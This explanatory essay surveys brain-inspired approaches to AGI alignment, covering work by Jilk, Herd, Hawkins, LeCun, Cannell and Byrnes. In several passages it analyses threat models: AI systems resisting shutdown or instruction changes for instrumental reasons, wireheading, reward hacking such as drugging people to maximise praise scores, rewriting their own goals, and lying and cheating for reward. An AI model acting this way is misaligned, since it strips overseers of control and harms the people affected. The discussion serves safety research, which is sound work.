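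People keep playing slot machines that pay out rarely and unpredictably, probably in part because of how they learn from unexpected rewards. An AI with a copied dopamine system might be prone to the same compulsion, and its builders could test for it before giving the AI important work.

However, this kind of inference is reliable only if the copy is accurate in the relevant respects. Evidence about gambling may carry over because it depends on the learning rule, but evidence about guilt carries over only if the builders have also copied whatever produces guilt. The word "neuromorphic" can make the likeness sound closer than it is. A note to the 2017 paper describes DeepMind as working mainly with neuromorphic deep learning methods, but a psychologist would have very little basis for predicting the behavior of a network with brain-like layers for vision and nothing resembling a hypothalamus.

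Minai goes further in *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment* (2025) and argues that our understanding of animals and humans should inform what we expect of AGI safety in general, because theirs is the only general intelligence that exists. Jilk and his co-authors' narrower claim is easier to defend because it concerns only machines that share human mechanisms.

The 2017 paper also disputes Bostrom's view that brain-like AGI is the least safe route. *Neuromorphic AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, gives one reason for that view: from-scratch AI might have a cleaner design that allows good theoretical guarantees. Jilk and his co-authors reply that nobody will be able to verify any AGI this way, because the real world is too unpredictable and no procedure can check every possible action in advance. Everitt and colleagues did not know whether any of the methods they reviewed would give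 stronger guarantees than the trust people might place in a brain-like machine. Even if Jilk and his co-authors are right, the positive case for brain-like AGI has to come from its drives and upbringing.

### Social drives and intelligence

The paper suggests that social drives may help make a machine intelligent. Newborn babies prefer looking at faces to most other patterns. This preference keeps a baby's attention on the people who talk to her, and she will later learn much of what she knows through language. Jilk and his co-authors therefore question the orthogonality thesis, at least for brain-like machines. They think the drives and the intelligence would be too intertwined for a builder to pair whatever goal they chose with whatever level of ability they chose.

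If they are right, even builders who cared nothing for safety would have to give a brain-like AGI an interest in people to get it working. But large language models have since learned language and much else from written text, with no innate interest in faces or company. So social drives are not necessary for every kind of intelligence, though a machine that learned the way a child does might still need them.

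An interest in people is also different from concern for them. A poker player studies the other players' faces to win their money. Even if a brain-like machine needed social curiosity to become intelligent, it would not follow that it needed compassion too.

*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) suggests starting the search for the warmer drives with oxytocin, a hormone that in mammals helps regulate the bonds between mates and between parents and young. Some of its receptors lie in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum central to reward, where they help make social contact rewarding. The paper proposes reverse-engineering this mechanism and building it into an AI. It also proposes that social events set off lasting activity, so that the machine keeps them in mind long enough to think about them. The aim is a machine with the temperament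 of a cheerful, good-natured dog, capable of lasting attachment.

In the formula, such a mechanism would raise *r* when the machine was in friendly contact with someone. This is more specific than a general wish for a sociable AI, but it names a brain region and a hormone rather than a circuit a programmer could write. The dog example also shows a limitation, because a dog can be devoted to its own household and still bite strangers. A bonding drive alone would not be enough to make a machine considerate towards the billions of people it never meets.

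### Drives that satiate

Human drives tend to weaken once satisfied, so the first slice of cake is delicious but the sixth is unpleasant. Jilk and his co-authors recommend copying this feature to prevent the kind of extreme behaviour in Bostrom's example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole earth into them.

Suppose a machine gets a reward of 1 for its first box of paperclips and half the previous reward for each box after that. However many boxes it makes, its total reward stays below 2. After ten boxes, all the boxes it could still make are worth about 0.002 together, so almost anything else the machine wants will matter more. Everitt and colleagues observe that the most serious side effects seem to occur when a system pushes a target to an extreme, and this kind of satiation removes much of the reason for doing that.

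But the machine may still act to make its reward more certain. Suppose that being fully satisfied tomorrow is worth 1, and that the machine estimates a 99% chance of it. A spare generator would raise the probability to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009. A second would raise it to 99.99%, a gain of 0.0009. The gains soon become tiny but never reach zero. If extra generators have no downside for the machine and it simply maximises expected reward, it has a reason to keep adding them forever, even though its drive is satiable.

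The pull is much stronger when the drive keeps coming back, as hunger does. Imagine a machine that earns 1 for each day it is satisfied and faces a 1% chance each day that someone will switch it off for good. What the threat costs it depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Weight on the next day's reward (*g*) | Value of its future with the threat | Value without the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
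| 0.99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 1,000 |

(The figures are illustrative.) A short-sighted machine gains little from removing the threat. For the most far-sighted one, removing it makes the future eleven times as valuable. Satiation limits the machine to one unit of satisfaction a day, but it doesn't limit how many days of satisfaction the machine wants.

Herd and colleagues describe an extreme version of this, in which an AGI alters its own reward system so that it always feels maximal reward (wireheading). Such an AGI would have nothing left to gain from the outside world except continued existence. They point out that it might still get rid of humanity, because that would be the only certain way to stop people from interfering.

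People mostly don't behave like this, and some of the reasons could apply to a machine. Security takes effort, and a person with several drives will usually prefer to do something else. The brain's learned estimates are also coarse. Someone who relied on experience alone would need thousands of days to notice the difference between a 99.9% and a 99.99% chance of getting dinner. An AGI that planned carefully could calculate the difference, so this protection would weaken as the AGI became more capable.

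A builder could also try to make the wish for certainty satiable, by having the machine treat any probability above 99% as good enough. The machine would then have no reason to buy the spare generator. But its reward would depend partly on its own confidence, and it could become more confident by avoiding bad news.

Learned desires are another weak point. Hunger and the need for warmth can be satiated, but money helps meet both and many other needs, so people learn to want it for its own sake, and no amount satiates that desire. A machine whose innate drives were all satiable could still learn a desire for computing power, say, that never switched off. To prevent this, builders would have to limit what the critic learns as well as the innate drives.

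The scale a builder uses to score satisfaction also affects whether a machine tries to survive. A builder might score hunger as −1 and a full stomach as 0, so that the best possible state is having nothing wrong. Everitt and colleagues report a 2016 result by Martin and co-authors about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In this model, death counts as a reward of 0. If all other rewards lie between −1 and 0, the agent will prefer to die, and may destroy itself once it is intelligent enough to work out how. Some researchers see this as a possible tripwire against superintelligence. With rewards between 0 and 1, the same agent would have a reason to stay alive. Both ranges are bounded, so limiting reward does not by itself make a machine unconcerned about its survival.

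### Upbringing

The last of the paper's main safety proposals is to raise the machine among many different people who treat it well and set it a good moral example. The paper cites a 1961 experiment in which Albert Bandura and colleagues found that children copied an adult's aggression. It also cites a 2016 study in which the psychologists Laura Michaelson and Yuko Munakata found that seeing how an adult treats someone else affects how willing preschoolers are to wait for a reward.

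Both findings suggest that children learn from how adults behave as well as from what adults tell them. A machine that learned the same way would pick up its trainers' bad habits too, and a commercial AGI would probably meet many people who lied to it or tried to trick it.

Praise also has no effect on a learner that doesn't find it rewarding. Suppose a machine has no drive for approval and has never learned to associate praise with anything it wants. When someone praises it for helping, *r* is 0, so if its estimate of the value of helping started at 0, it stays at 0. The machine could learn to predict the praise perfectly without coming to value helping. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes rejects the idea that raising an AGI in a loving family is enough to make it safe.

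### What a partial copy leaves out

Everitt and colleagues discuss Bostrom's objection that a brain-like AGI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. They also report the worry that even an exact copy might behave worse than the person it was copied from, because its abilities and environment would be different.

If humans have a reluctance to deceive that is separate from their drive for approval, builders who don't recognise this might copy only the drive. The machine would then have a strong motive to appear good and much less to stop it from lying.

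In this respect, brain-like AGI looks less safe than a faithful emulation, but not obviously less safe than from-scratch AI, which never had human safeguards. The added risk compared with from-scratch AI comes mainly from copying a harmful motive without whatever restrains it, for example, copying rivalry without shame. The 2017 paper's point about verification does not resolve this objection, because some designs may lack more of what matters for safety than others, even if nobody can prove any AGI safe.

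People differ in many details of brain and temperament, and most are still reasonably decent, so human motives can evidently tolerate some change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the differences between healthy people are small compared with leaving out a whole drive, and natural selection has had a long time to remove the combinations that worked worst.

### Whether the motives would last

Social drives, satiation and a good upbringing all shape the motives that a machine starts with, but none of them would stop it from rewriting those motives later. Herd and colleagues took up that problem in their 2019 chapter, arguing that an AGI's goals can change even if it never edits its own code.

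One way motives can change is through ordinary learning. A person can learn to like mushrooms, for example, and the spread of value described by the prediction-error formula makes such changes easy. The paper calls this motivation drift, and remarks that people pursue wealth, redecorating and stamp collecting while their neighbours go hungry. An engineer could prevent it by fixing the goals permanently and letting nothing else become valuable in its own right.

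But fixed goals can go wrong as the machine's understanding changes, which the authors call representation drift. A machine whose fixed goal is to make people happy may at first do so in conventional ways. As it learns more, its idea of what counts as happiness may change, and it may decide that forcibly giving everyone heroin meets the same goal better.

Human motivation partly protects against this. The authors borrow the example of a Christian who loses their faith but still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor. The Christian first helped in order to follow God's word, but long association has made helping rewarding even without that belief. The mechanism that makes people's preferences change over time also helps them keep their values when their world view changes.

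Deliberate editing is harder to guard against. Omohundro argues that an agent should refuse to change its goals because the change would make it less likely to achieve its present ones. According to Everitt and colleagues, this argument works only if the agent predicts the consequences of its actions and judges them by its current goals, foresees how an edit would change its later behaviour, and has a reward function that does not itself favour the edit.

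A copy of the human reward system might fail the first condition. Herd and colleagues explain that people seem to predict detailed consequences for only some of their decisions, because this takes far more computation than relying on learned estimates of value. If new pleasures have been rewarding before, a learner that relies on such estimates may expect a new source of easy reward to be good too. It could then edit itself to obtain that reward, sacrificing everything else it cared about. Herd and colleagues suggest a hybrid that uses quick estimates to choose what to think about but has to predict the consequences before it acts, especially before it changes its own motives. They think this is possible in principle but may be too difficult in practice.

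The authors concluded that designers face a dilemma. A human-like motivation system makes representation drift much less dangerous but increases the risk of motivation drift and deliberate editing, while fixed goals do the reverse. They leaned towards the human-like system on most points other than editing. One of their reasons was that most people are, arguably, benevolent enough to use nearly unlimited power to improve other people's lives and prevent disasters such as nuclear war.

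### Herd's change of mind and Jilk's defence

Herd later wrote in an online forum comment that he no longer thinks the 2017 paper's approach is adequate for aligning AGI, even fairly human-like AGI. He thinks such a machine probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He called Byrnes's work on the problem extensive but lonely. He also argued that even a machine with those instincts could be dangerous, because people behave well only within a particular kind of society, and an AGI would not live under the same conditions.

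As evidence, he pointed to genocide and slavery. He does not think psychopaths or false beliefs explain these on their own. Ordinary people with normal social instincts also take part, partly because they persuade themselves that the victims deserve it or are not really human, and partly because they fear for their families if they object.

Herd's doubt about reverse-engineering could disappear if neuroscientists found the circuits, but his point about society would apply even to a perfect copy of a human brain. It also weakens the earlier claim that most people would use nearly unlimited power well. Hardly anyone has ever held such power, and most people's good behaviour has developed among others of roughly equal strength who could retaliate or withdraw their help.

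Jilk continued to defend the approach in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an essay he submitted to a competition on the future of AI. He argues for a machine that resembles humans throughout, with people rearing and educating it much as they would a child. His main argument is that people have thousands of years of experience raising children and about a century of psychological research on it, but no experience raising an alien mind. He also thinks that a machine brought up in human culture would come to see itself as partly continuous with humanity. He thanks Herd for his help with the ideas and notes that they disagree on many points.

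Jilk admits that nobody could know what goals such a machine would have as an adult, any more than parents can know what their children will want. Its teachers might give it certain goals, but it could change them and probably would. He says the best people could hope for is that one of its lasting goals would be to preserve humanity as its creator and the source of its culture. He compares this to many people's wish to protect animals, which he thinks is strongest among those who don't depend on animals to survive. The comparison is not very comforting, because people also keep billions of animals in factory farms.

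He accepts these uncertainties because he thinks the alternative is worse. He cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, which implies a 54% chance by 2100, and he adds engineered diseases and other threats. He doubts that governments will ever reduce these risks enough, so he regards a friendly AGI as perhaps the only lasting protection. To protect people, the AGI would have to take some control over human behaviour and institutions. He expects it to need people at first to run the power stations and repair the computers, which would give it a reason to keep them safe until robots could do the work.

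Risk would accumulate under Jilk's own proposal too. If the machine had a 1% chance each year of abandoning its goal of preserving humanity, the chance that it would do so by 2100 would also be 54%. Jilk gives no reason to think the yearly chance would be much lower, and his remark that people change their goals all the time suggests it could be higher.

One reader of the essay argued that even small errors in the copy would greatly reduce safety, because a mind very close to the human average could still be severely paranoid and would produce delusions millions of times faster than a person. Human laboratories can dismiss a researcher who loses touch with reality, and researchers can stop a colleague from seizing power. Another reader asked why the machine would respond to its upbringing as a well-behaved child does. Byrnes replied that anyone persuaded by Jilk should next work out how human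 social instincts work, in enough detail to write them into source code. He called this an open problem and expected the answer to involve circuits in the hypothalamus and chemical receptors in the striatum.

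## Copying the cortex and leaving out the old drives

Nobody yet knows how to write human social instincts as source code, but Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun have each proposed a brain-inspired machine that would not require it. Hawkins would copy the part of the brain that he thinks produces intelligence and leave out the parts responsible for hunger, fear and the wish to survive. LeCun would have programmers write a set of fixed drives by hand, so that the machine could learn almost everything except its ultimate goals.

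### Hawkins's cortex without an old brain

Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, before he took up neuroscience full time. His book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) divides the brain into a new part, the neocortex, and an old part, which is everything else. The neocortex makes up most of the human cortex. Spread flat, it would be about the size of a large dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick.

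He thinks engineers can copy the neocortex because its circuits look much the same in the regions that handle vision, touch and language. This suggests that these regions all use one learning algorithm on different inputs. The visual cortex of blind people takes on other work, which is further evidence. If he is right, the algorithm may be fairly simple, and most of the complexity in an adult's neocortex comes from learning.

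In Hawkins's theory, the neocortex consists of many thousands of small units called cortical columns, each of which learns its own models of things. When someone runs a finger over a coffee cup, the column that receives touch from that fingertip records what the finger feels and where on the cup, using coordinates attached to the cup. As the finger moves, the column predicts the next sensation and corrects its model when the prediction is wrong. Other columns model the same cup from sight or from other fingers, and the columns settle on what the object is by a kind of vote. Hawkins thinks people learn abstract ideas such as democracy in the same way.

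On this account, the neocortex can work out how to reach a goal but does not supply one. Hawkins compares it to a map, which "has no motivations on its own". In people, the motivation comes from the old brain. If a hungry person thinks of two places to find food, and the route to one crosses a field where tigers live, old-brain circuits react to the thought of tigers and the person drops that plan.

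A machine with only a neocortex would therefore have no reason to do anything. Hawkins accepts this, saying that nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, Hawkins would omit survival instincts and emotions or replace them with an "Old Brain equivalent". The designers would set the machine's goals through this replacement.

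Hawkins concludes that such machines would carry some risk but not an existential one. His main reason is that the machines will have only the brain that people give them, according to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about his conversation with the writer Sam Harris. In the book he adds that designers can include safety features. For example, his car obeys the pedals unless it detects an obstacle, in which case it brakes by itself.

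He also considers a machine that pursues a harmful goal and can't be stopped. He argues that this would require two unlikely conditions. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. It would also have to control enough of the world's resources to defeat every attempt to stop it. People already try to keep any one person from having that kind of power, for instance by requiring more than one person to launch a nuclear missile.

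Many neuroscientists would object to dividing the brain into old and new parts. Birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and the neocortex needs supposedly old structures, such as the thalamus and basal ganglia, to think at all. Byrnes keeps Hawkins's idea of dividing the brain but draws the boundary between his learning and steering subsystems. Hawkins's proposal still works with this boundary, because a builder could copy the whole learning subsystem and omit the innate drives.

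### Who writes the replacement

Byrnes agrees with Hawkins that goals are separate from intelligence. But he objects that somebody has to write the program that replaces the old brain, and that Hawkins does not explain what should be in it.

Suppose the artificial neocortex proposes plans for the Mars colony and the program that replaces the old drives judges them. The judging program has to be fairly simple, because one that understood the world well enough to assess plans on their merits would be another intelligent machine, and its builders would have to give it goals too. The neocortex works out that the colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. For the robot to go and look for lubricant, the judging program has to mark the oxygen machine as good because it leads to the colony, then the gear, then the lubricant. The prediction-error formula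 describes this backward spread of value, and the program would carry it out without representing what a gear or a lubricant is.

Writing a machine's drives can go wrong in the code itself, as with the AI that gets its reward from a bank balance, or in what the machine learns from the code. Byrnes illustrates how learned values can work against the code by citing a section of Hawkins's book on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins approves of people doing this, but a machine might also thwart the drives its designers wrote.

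A member of Numenta's forum dismissed this kind of worry as fear, uncertainty and doubt in *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a discussion on the site of the company Hawkins co-founded. The member argued that the basal ganglia make the decisions and that motivation really comes from the reward and punishment signals they receive. Byrnes could accept all of that and still worry, because a programmer would have to decide when to send the signals.

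Nobody would have to design a machine to ignore later instructions, either. Byrnes borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner is coming to ask for tea instead, goal preservation gives the robot a reason to switch off its microphone. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to avoid being turned off, so a machine built without a survival instinct would still have a reason to survive.

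The comparison with a car's automatic brakes is also weaker than it looks, since those brakes work partly because the car has no goal that they frustrate. A program that stopped an AGI from copying itself would be a simple device that had to restrain something much cleverer. Byrnes would install one anyway, since it could prevent accidents while the AGI was still learning. He expects it to keep working later only if the AGI wants it to.

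Hawkins's point about resources is more convincing, at least for a machine that can only give advice. But people would have to give a machine that builds colonies control of factories, transport and communications before it could do the job, so the point is weaker in that case.

A more cautious builder could give the machine no goals beyond learning and answering questions, and let people decide what to do with the answers. Byrnes once liked a version of this, a cortex that learns only by prediction and receives no reward. He became less enthusiastic, partly because he now thinks reward guides thought as well as action. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts, trying out ideas and abandoning dead ends, and Byrnes thinks they learn these habits because the habits are rewarded. Without reward, a machine might answer only the questions it can answer immediately. He admits he could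 be wrong. Language models give his view some support. They learn a great deal by prediction alone, but developers have used reinforcement learning to make them better at long chains of reasoning. He also expects people to want robots, whatever the safest design turns out to be.

### LeCun's fixed drives

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that an autonomous machine needs drives of its own. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, describes the parts of his design below and suggests a rough counterpart in the brain for each.

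| Part | What it does | LeCun's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world | Sensory areas of the cortex |
| World model | Predicts what would follow from possible actions | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is for the machine, by fixed rules | Reward structures in the basal ganglia, "including the amygdala" |
| Critic | Learns to predict future intrinsic cost | Part of the prefrontal cortex |
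| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | Overlaps with the hippocampus |
| Actor | Proposes and carries out actions | Areas that plan movement |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts for the current task | Prefrontal areas that direct attention |

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so pain scores high and pleasure scores low. To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the two cost modules score each state. The actor revises the sequence until the total is low, carries out the first action or two, and then plans again. The score for a state *s* is:

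C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's estimate. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

LeCun suggests that a robot's drives could include a hunger term that rises as its battery runs down and a pain term for heat or excessive force. They could also include curiosity, a liking for human company and praise, and a dislike of human pain. Holding a dangerous tool could carry a high penalty.

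The critic learns from memory by comparing the cost it predicted for a past state with the intrinsic cost that followed. If a robot that leaves its charger half charged tends to run low on power later, the critic learns to predict a high cost for leaving early, before the power runs low. LeCun thinks human fear and elation may be predictions of this kind, and that machines built to his design will inevitably have some equivalent of emotions.

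LeCun compares the intrinsic cost, which never learns, to the amygdala. The amygdala is more like the critic because it does learn, as when a wasp sting makes the sight of wasps frightening. In Byrnes's scheme, the fixed drives are in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which LeCun does not mention. LeCun calls the parallels somewhat speculative and says he did not design the architecture as a model of the brain, so the mismatch does not harm the engineering. It would mislead a builder who looked in the amygdala for innate drives to copy.

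LeCun's main safety claim is that the intrinsic cost module must not be changed by learning or from outside, to prevent collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Some of the module's terms could be safety guardrails. Meta AI's post about the design, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, lists breaking hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things the module would penalise.

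Even when the drives are locked, their weights can change. LeCun lets the configurator adjust these weights, the *u* values, so that the machine can concentrate on different goals at different times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot can either push past someone, which scores 10 on the term for human pain, or wait, which scores 4 on a term for unfinished work. With both weights at 1, the robot waits, because it picks the lower score. If the configurator lowers the weight on human pain to 0.3, pushing scores only 3 and the robot pushes, although nobody has changed the code for either drive. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the drives, including the guardrails, hard to control, and he recommends changing only the weights. But in this example, changing one weight is enough to make the robot push. A builder could set a minimum weight for each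 guardrail, though LeCun doesn't propose one.

The guardrails also don't directly control habits. LeCun wants the machine to turn plans it has worked out carefully into quick reactions, as a learner driver eventually stops thinking about the clutch. In the quick mode, the actor chooses an action directly from the situation, without using the world model or the cost modules. A habit learned from safe plans will probably be safe in similar situations, but in a new one, nothing in that mode checks the action against the drives before the machine acts.

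### Writing kindness by hand

In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that several of LeCun's suggested drives would motivate the machine to avoid human control. A machine that wants to avoid hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply, since people might not recharge it. Pain gives it a reason to get away from anyone who could hurt it, and curiosity gives it a reason to escape anyone who might keep it bored.

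Deleting these drives would not solve the problem, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give it reasons to seek control. Byrnes thinks that neither good treatment nor a loving upbringing would be enough unless the machine also had an intrinsic wish to be kind.

So a great deal depends on the social drives, which LeCun describes in only a few phrases. Byrnes guesses how a programmer might build them. The robot would record video, and human raters would score each frame from 1 to 10 for people nearby, people interacting with the robot, joy, praise and pain. The programmer would train a network to reproduce the ratings, combine the ratings into a single score with pain counting against it, and freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost module.

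The robot could strap people into beds and give them a constant supply of heroin, and they would thank it deliriously for keeping the drip running. It would have plenty of company, joy and praise, and no sign of pain. Byrnes says that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this. He doesn't claim that it certainly would, since he himself knows heroin would feel good and still doesn't seek it.

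The frozen network and the critic can both misjudge situations unlike any they learned from, and the machine searches for whatever they will score well. Byrnes imagines the machine watching films of happy people because the network rates them highly, then editing films of its own. It may find some odd texture that scores even higher but contains no happy people. The critic can make similar mistakes about plans, and a machine that can invent new technology will have very many unfamiliar plans to search through.

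One reader replied that LeCun's cost module would receive the world model's description of the situation rather than raw video, which might make the scoring more reliable. Byrnes agreed that this could help with one of the two problems, but it raises another. The world model keeps learning after the programmers lock the cost module, so a pattern that stood for a person in pain at that time may stand for something else a year later. The reader suggested slowing the world model's learning until its higher-level concepts hardly changed over five years. That would make the locked module more reliable, but the machine would be slow to learn new ideas.

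In talks since the paper, LeCun's general answer has been that a machine of this kind can act only to minimise its costs, so guardrails among those costs will constrain everything it does. That is an advantage over a system whose goals nobody wrote down. But the approach still relies on the cost terms giving the right score in situations their programmers never saw, and Byrnes disputes that they will. Byrnes had the impression that LeCun opposed research on the problem, and asked him to say so plainly if this was wrong.

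### Curiosity and control

Hawkins assumes designers can choose which drives to omit. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, doubts they have that much choice. He thinks the simplest human drives are curiosity and empowerment (the wish for control over one's surroundings), and that an AGI can hardly do without them.

His reason is that a player in an arcade game collects points every few seconds, but a learner in the real world may act for a long time before anything rewarding happens. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, a machine choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from. Curiosity rewards the machine for each new thing it finds out, and empowerment rewards it for each new thing it becomes able to do.

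Researchers have a mathematical definition of empowerment. In a world without chance, it comes to:

empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the agent can bring about)

A robot that can reach 8 positions in a closed room has an empowerment of 3 bits. If it opens the door and can reach 32, it has 5 bits. If someone switches it off, only one outcome is left and its empowerment is 0. A robot that valued only empowerment would open doors and resist being switched off, even with no task to finish and no fear of death. Cannell thinks people come to fear death in much the same way. A newborn has no concept of death, but anyone who wants to keep their options open will see death as a disaster once they understand it.

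He calls these drives completely unsafe on their own. He would use them to get learning started and add altruism or empathy to direct the result. He expects empathy to be the more fragile part because it depends on the machine's learned understanding of other minds.

Byrnes accepts most of this but thinks only curiosity has to be built in, because a curious machine that can plan will see that control helps it find things out. He would add an innate interest in people and their language, because a purely curious machine might spend its time on clouds, pebbles or an endless mathematical pattern. The disagreement matters because a programmer could leave out or weaken a separate drive for control, but would have no separate piece of code to remove if the wish for control follows from curiosity and planning.

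Language models learned without social drives, and they didn't need curiosity to find training material either, so the strongest form of Cannell's claim is too broad. His argument applies better to machines that learn by exploring, which Hawkins and LeCun both want. LeCun includes curiosity to give the world model varied experience. Hawkins's columns learn by moving a sensor over objects, so some part of the machine has to choose where to move it next.

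### What the builders have so far

The working systems mainly cover the learning half of these designs. Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project in 2024 to turn Hawkins's theory into open-source software, and the project later became an independent non-profit. Its first system, Monty, learns to recognise objects by moving a sensor across them, much as a person feels a cup with a finger.

In 2025, LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned mostly from internet video and could then plan simple movements for a robot arm. People gave it a picture of the result they wanted, and it chose actions that it predicted would bring the scene closer to the picture. It had no hunger, curiosity or empathy, so its success is evidence for LeCun's ideas about prediction but doesn't test the drives he proposed. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine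 Intelligence, which continues the work on world models.

The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has backed AGI research based on neuroscience, including a team called Obelisk that set out to build brain-inspired learning agents. Astera wants to build brain-like AGI, and it also employs Byrnes, one of the main critics of doing so carelessly, to work on safety.

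Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to work on intelligence first and motives later. He compares this to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species that includes only a few vague sentences on whether the species will care about people. He would halt the rest of such a programme until somebody had answered that question, partly because it might have no workable answer. For example, a good human character might depend on growing up in a human body, among other people and at human speed.

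Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, assumes that the order has not changed. Somebody has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and has a powerful machine in the laboratory, which lies and cheats for reward. Other groups are at most a year or two behind, and possibly only months. The programmers can put any reward function into the code, and they ask Byrnes which one to use. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and he looks for a better answer in the drives behind human compassion and pride.

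## Copying the drives behind compassion and pride

Byrnes sees two broad answers he could give those programmers. In what he calls controlled AGI, the builders decide what the machine should want, such as a better solar cell with no disastrous side effects, and try to make it want exactly that. In social-instinct AGI, they work out which innate drives lead people to care about each other, remove the nasty ones and put the rest into the machine. The builders don't choose its goals directly, but let them develop from those drives and its experience.

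When he first drew this distinction in 2022, he recommended work on both, but by 2026 he was much more pessimistic about control. Nobody has seen a controlled general intelligence, whereas some people do turn out kind and honest. He argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and that if people can't, no plan will work.

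The argument depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". If a machine were human in every respect, its builders could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it would have no human childhood, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a human skull, and its builders would probably understand only part of the circuitry they copied. They would need to know how innate drives and experience combine to produce kindness, in enough detail to predict what an altered version would do.

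### The evidence for two subsystems

The plan relies on Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. He estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain. The steering subsystem contains specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold. In *Two subsystems*, he compares these rules to the lines of code in a tax program that attach a certain form for companies in Texas.

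One of Byrnes's arguments is that the brain processes each sense twice. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns, and also to the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure with innate detectors. Byrnes thinks animals need this duplication, though the neuroscientist David Linden treats it as clumsy design. A mouse's genes can't connect its running-away circuit to the cortical cells that represent a swooping bird, because what the mouse sees as it grows up determines which cells those are. An innate reaction therefore needs an innate detector. Fruit flies process smell similarly, with one pathway to a structure that learns and another to one that handles innate responses.

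He also compares the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, across species. It makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour takes a lot of learning tissue, but they don't help much in deciding whether that tissue starts out blank.

Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist who wrote the Asterisk essay on the brain's many cost functions, supports the division and adds evidence from animal experiments. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put detailed instructions in those regions and a general-purpose learner elsewhere, but regulating a body might also require many cell types. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons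 in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company.

Songbirds show that a reward can depend on something the animal has learned and on its social situation. A drive for compassion would need both features. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Dopamine cells in its brain respond to whether each note comes closer to the remembered one, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. However, the experiments don't show any animal drawing reward from another's feelings.

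Hawkins's division of the brain into old and new parts resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s. Byrnes's division doesn't depend on one part being older, because he thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

The dispute over whether the cortex starts out blank is harder to settle. Many evolutionary psychologists believe that genes build specialised content into it. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes one such proposal, a dedicated "norm system" that lets people learn local rules, obey them and punish those who don't. Byrnes would explain the same behaviour with general learning and a few social rewards. If the norm system exists, a builder who copied only the rewards would leave out part of what makes people follow rules. Even Marblestone describes the division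 between the cortex and the steering subsystem as a matter of degree, since the steering subsystem can rewire itself a little and the cortex has some structure from the start.

### From someone else's pain to a reward

Marblestone tells a story about feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a fellow scientist he admires. He says the unpleasantness comes largely from innate circuits, but those circuits contain no concept of a scientist or of admiration. The question of how an innate circuit can respond to a learned concept is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named.

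Byrnes's first attempt, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), only suggested what kind of algorithm might work. He proposed a specific circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Suppose a girl is drawing at a table when her father, across the room, hits his thumb with a hammer and yells. Detectors in her brainstem respond to human voices, faces and ways of walking. Byrnes thinks they all switch on the same signal, so the yell turns on what he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

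The flag can also come on when nobody is there, because small groups of cells in the striatum and amygdala learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. After a few frights, the word "spider" is enough to make someone jumpy, since one of these predictors has learned that thoughts of spiders come before alarm. In the same way, the girl's flag can come on when she only thinks about her father.

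The yell also pulls her attention away from the drawing. Otherwise, her predictors would connect the alarm with whatever she had been thinking about, and she might become nervous about drawing.

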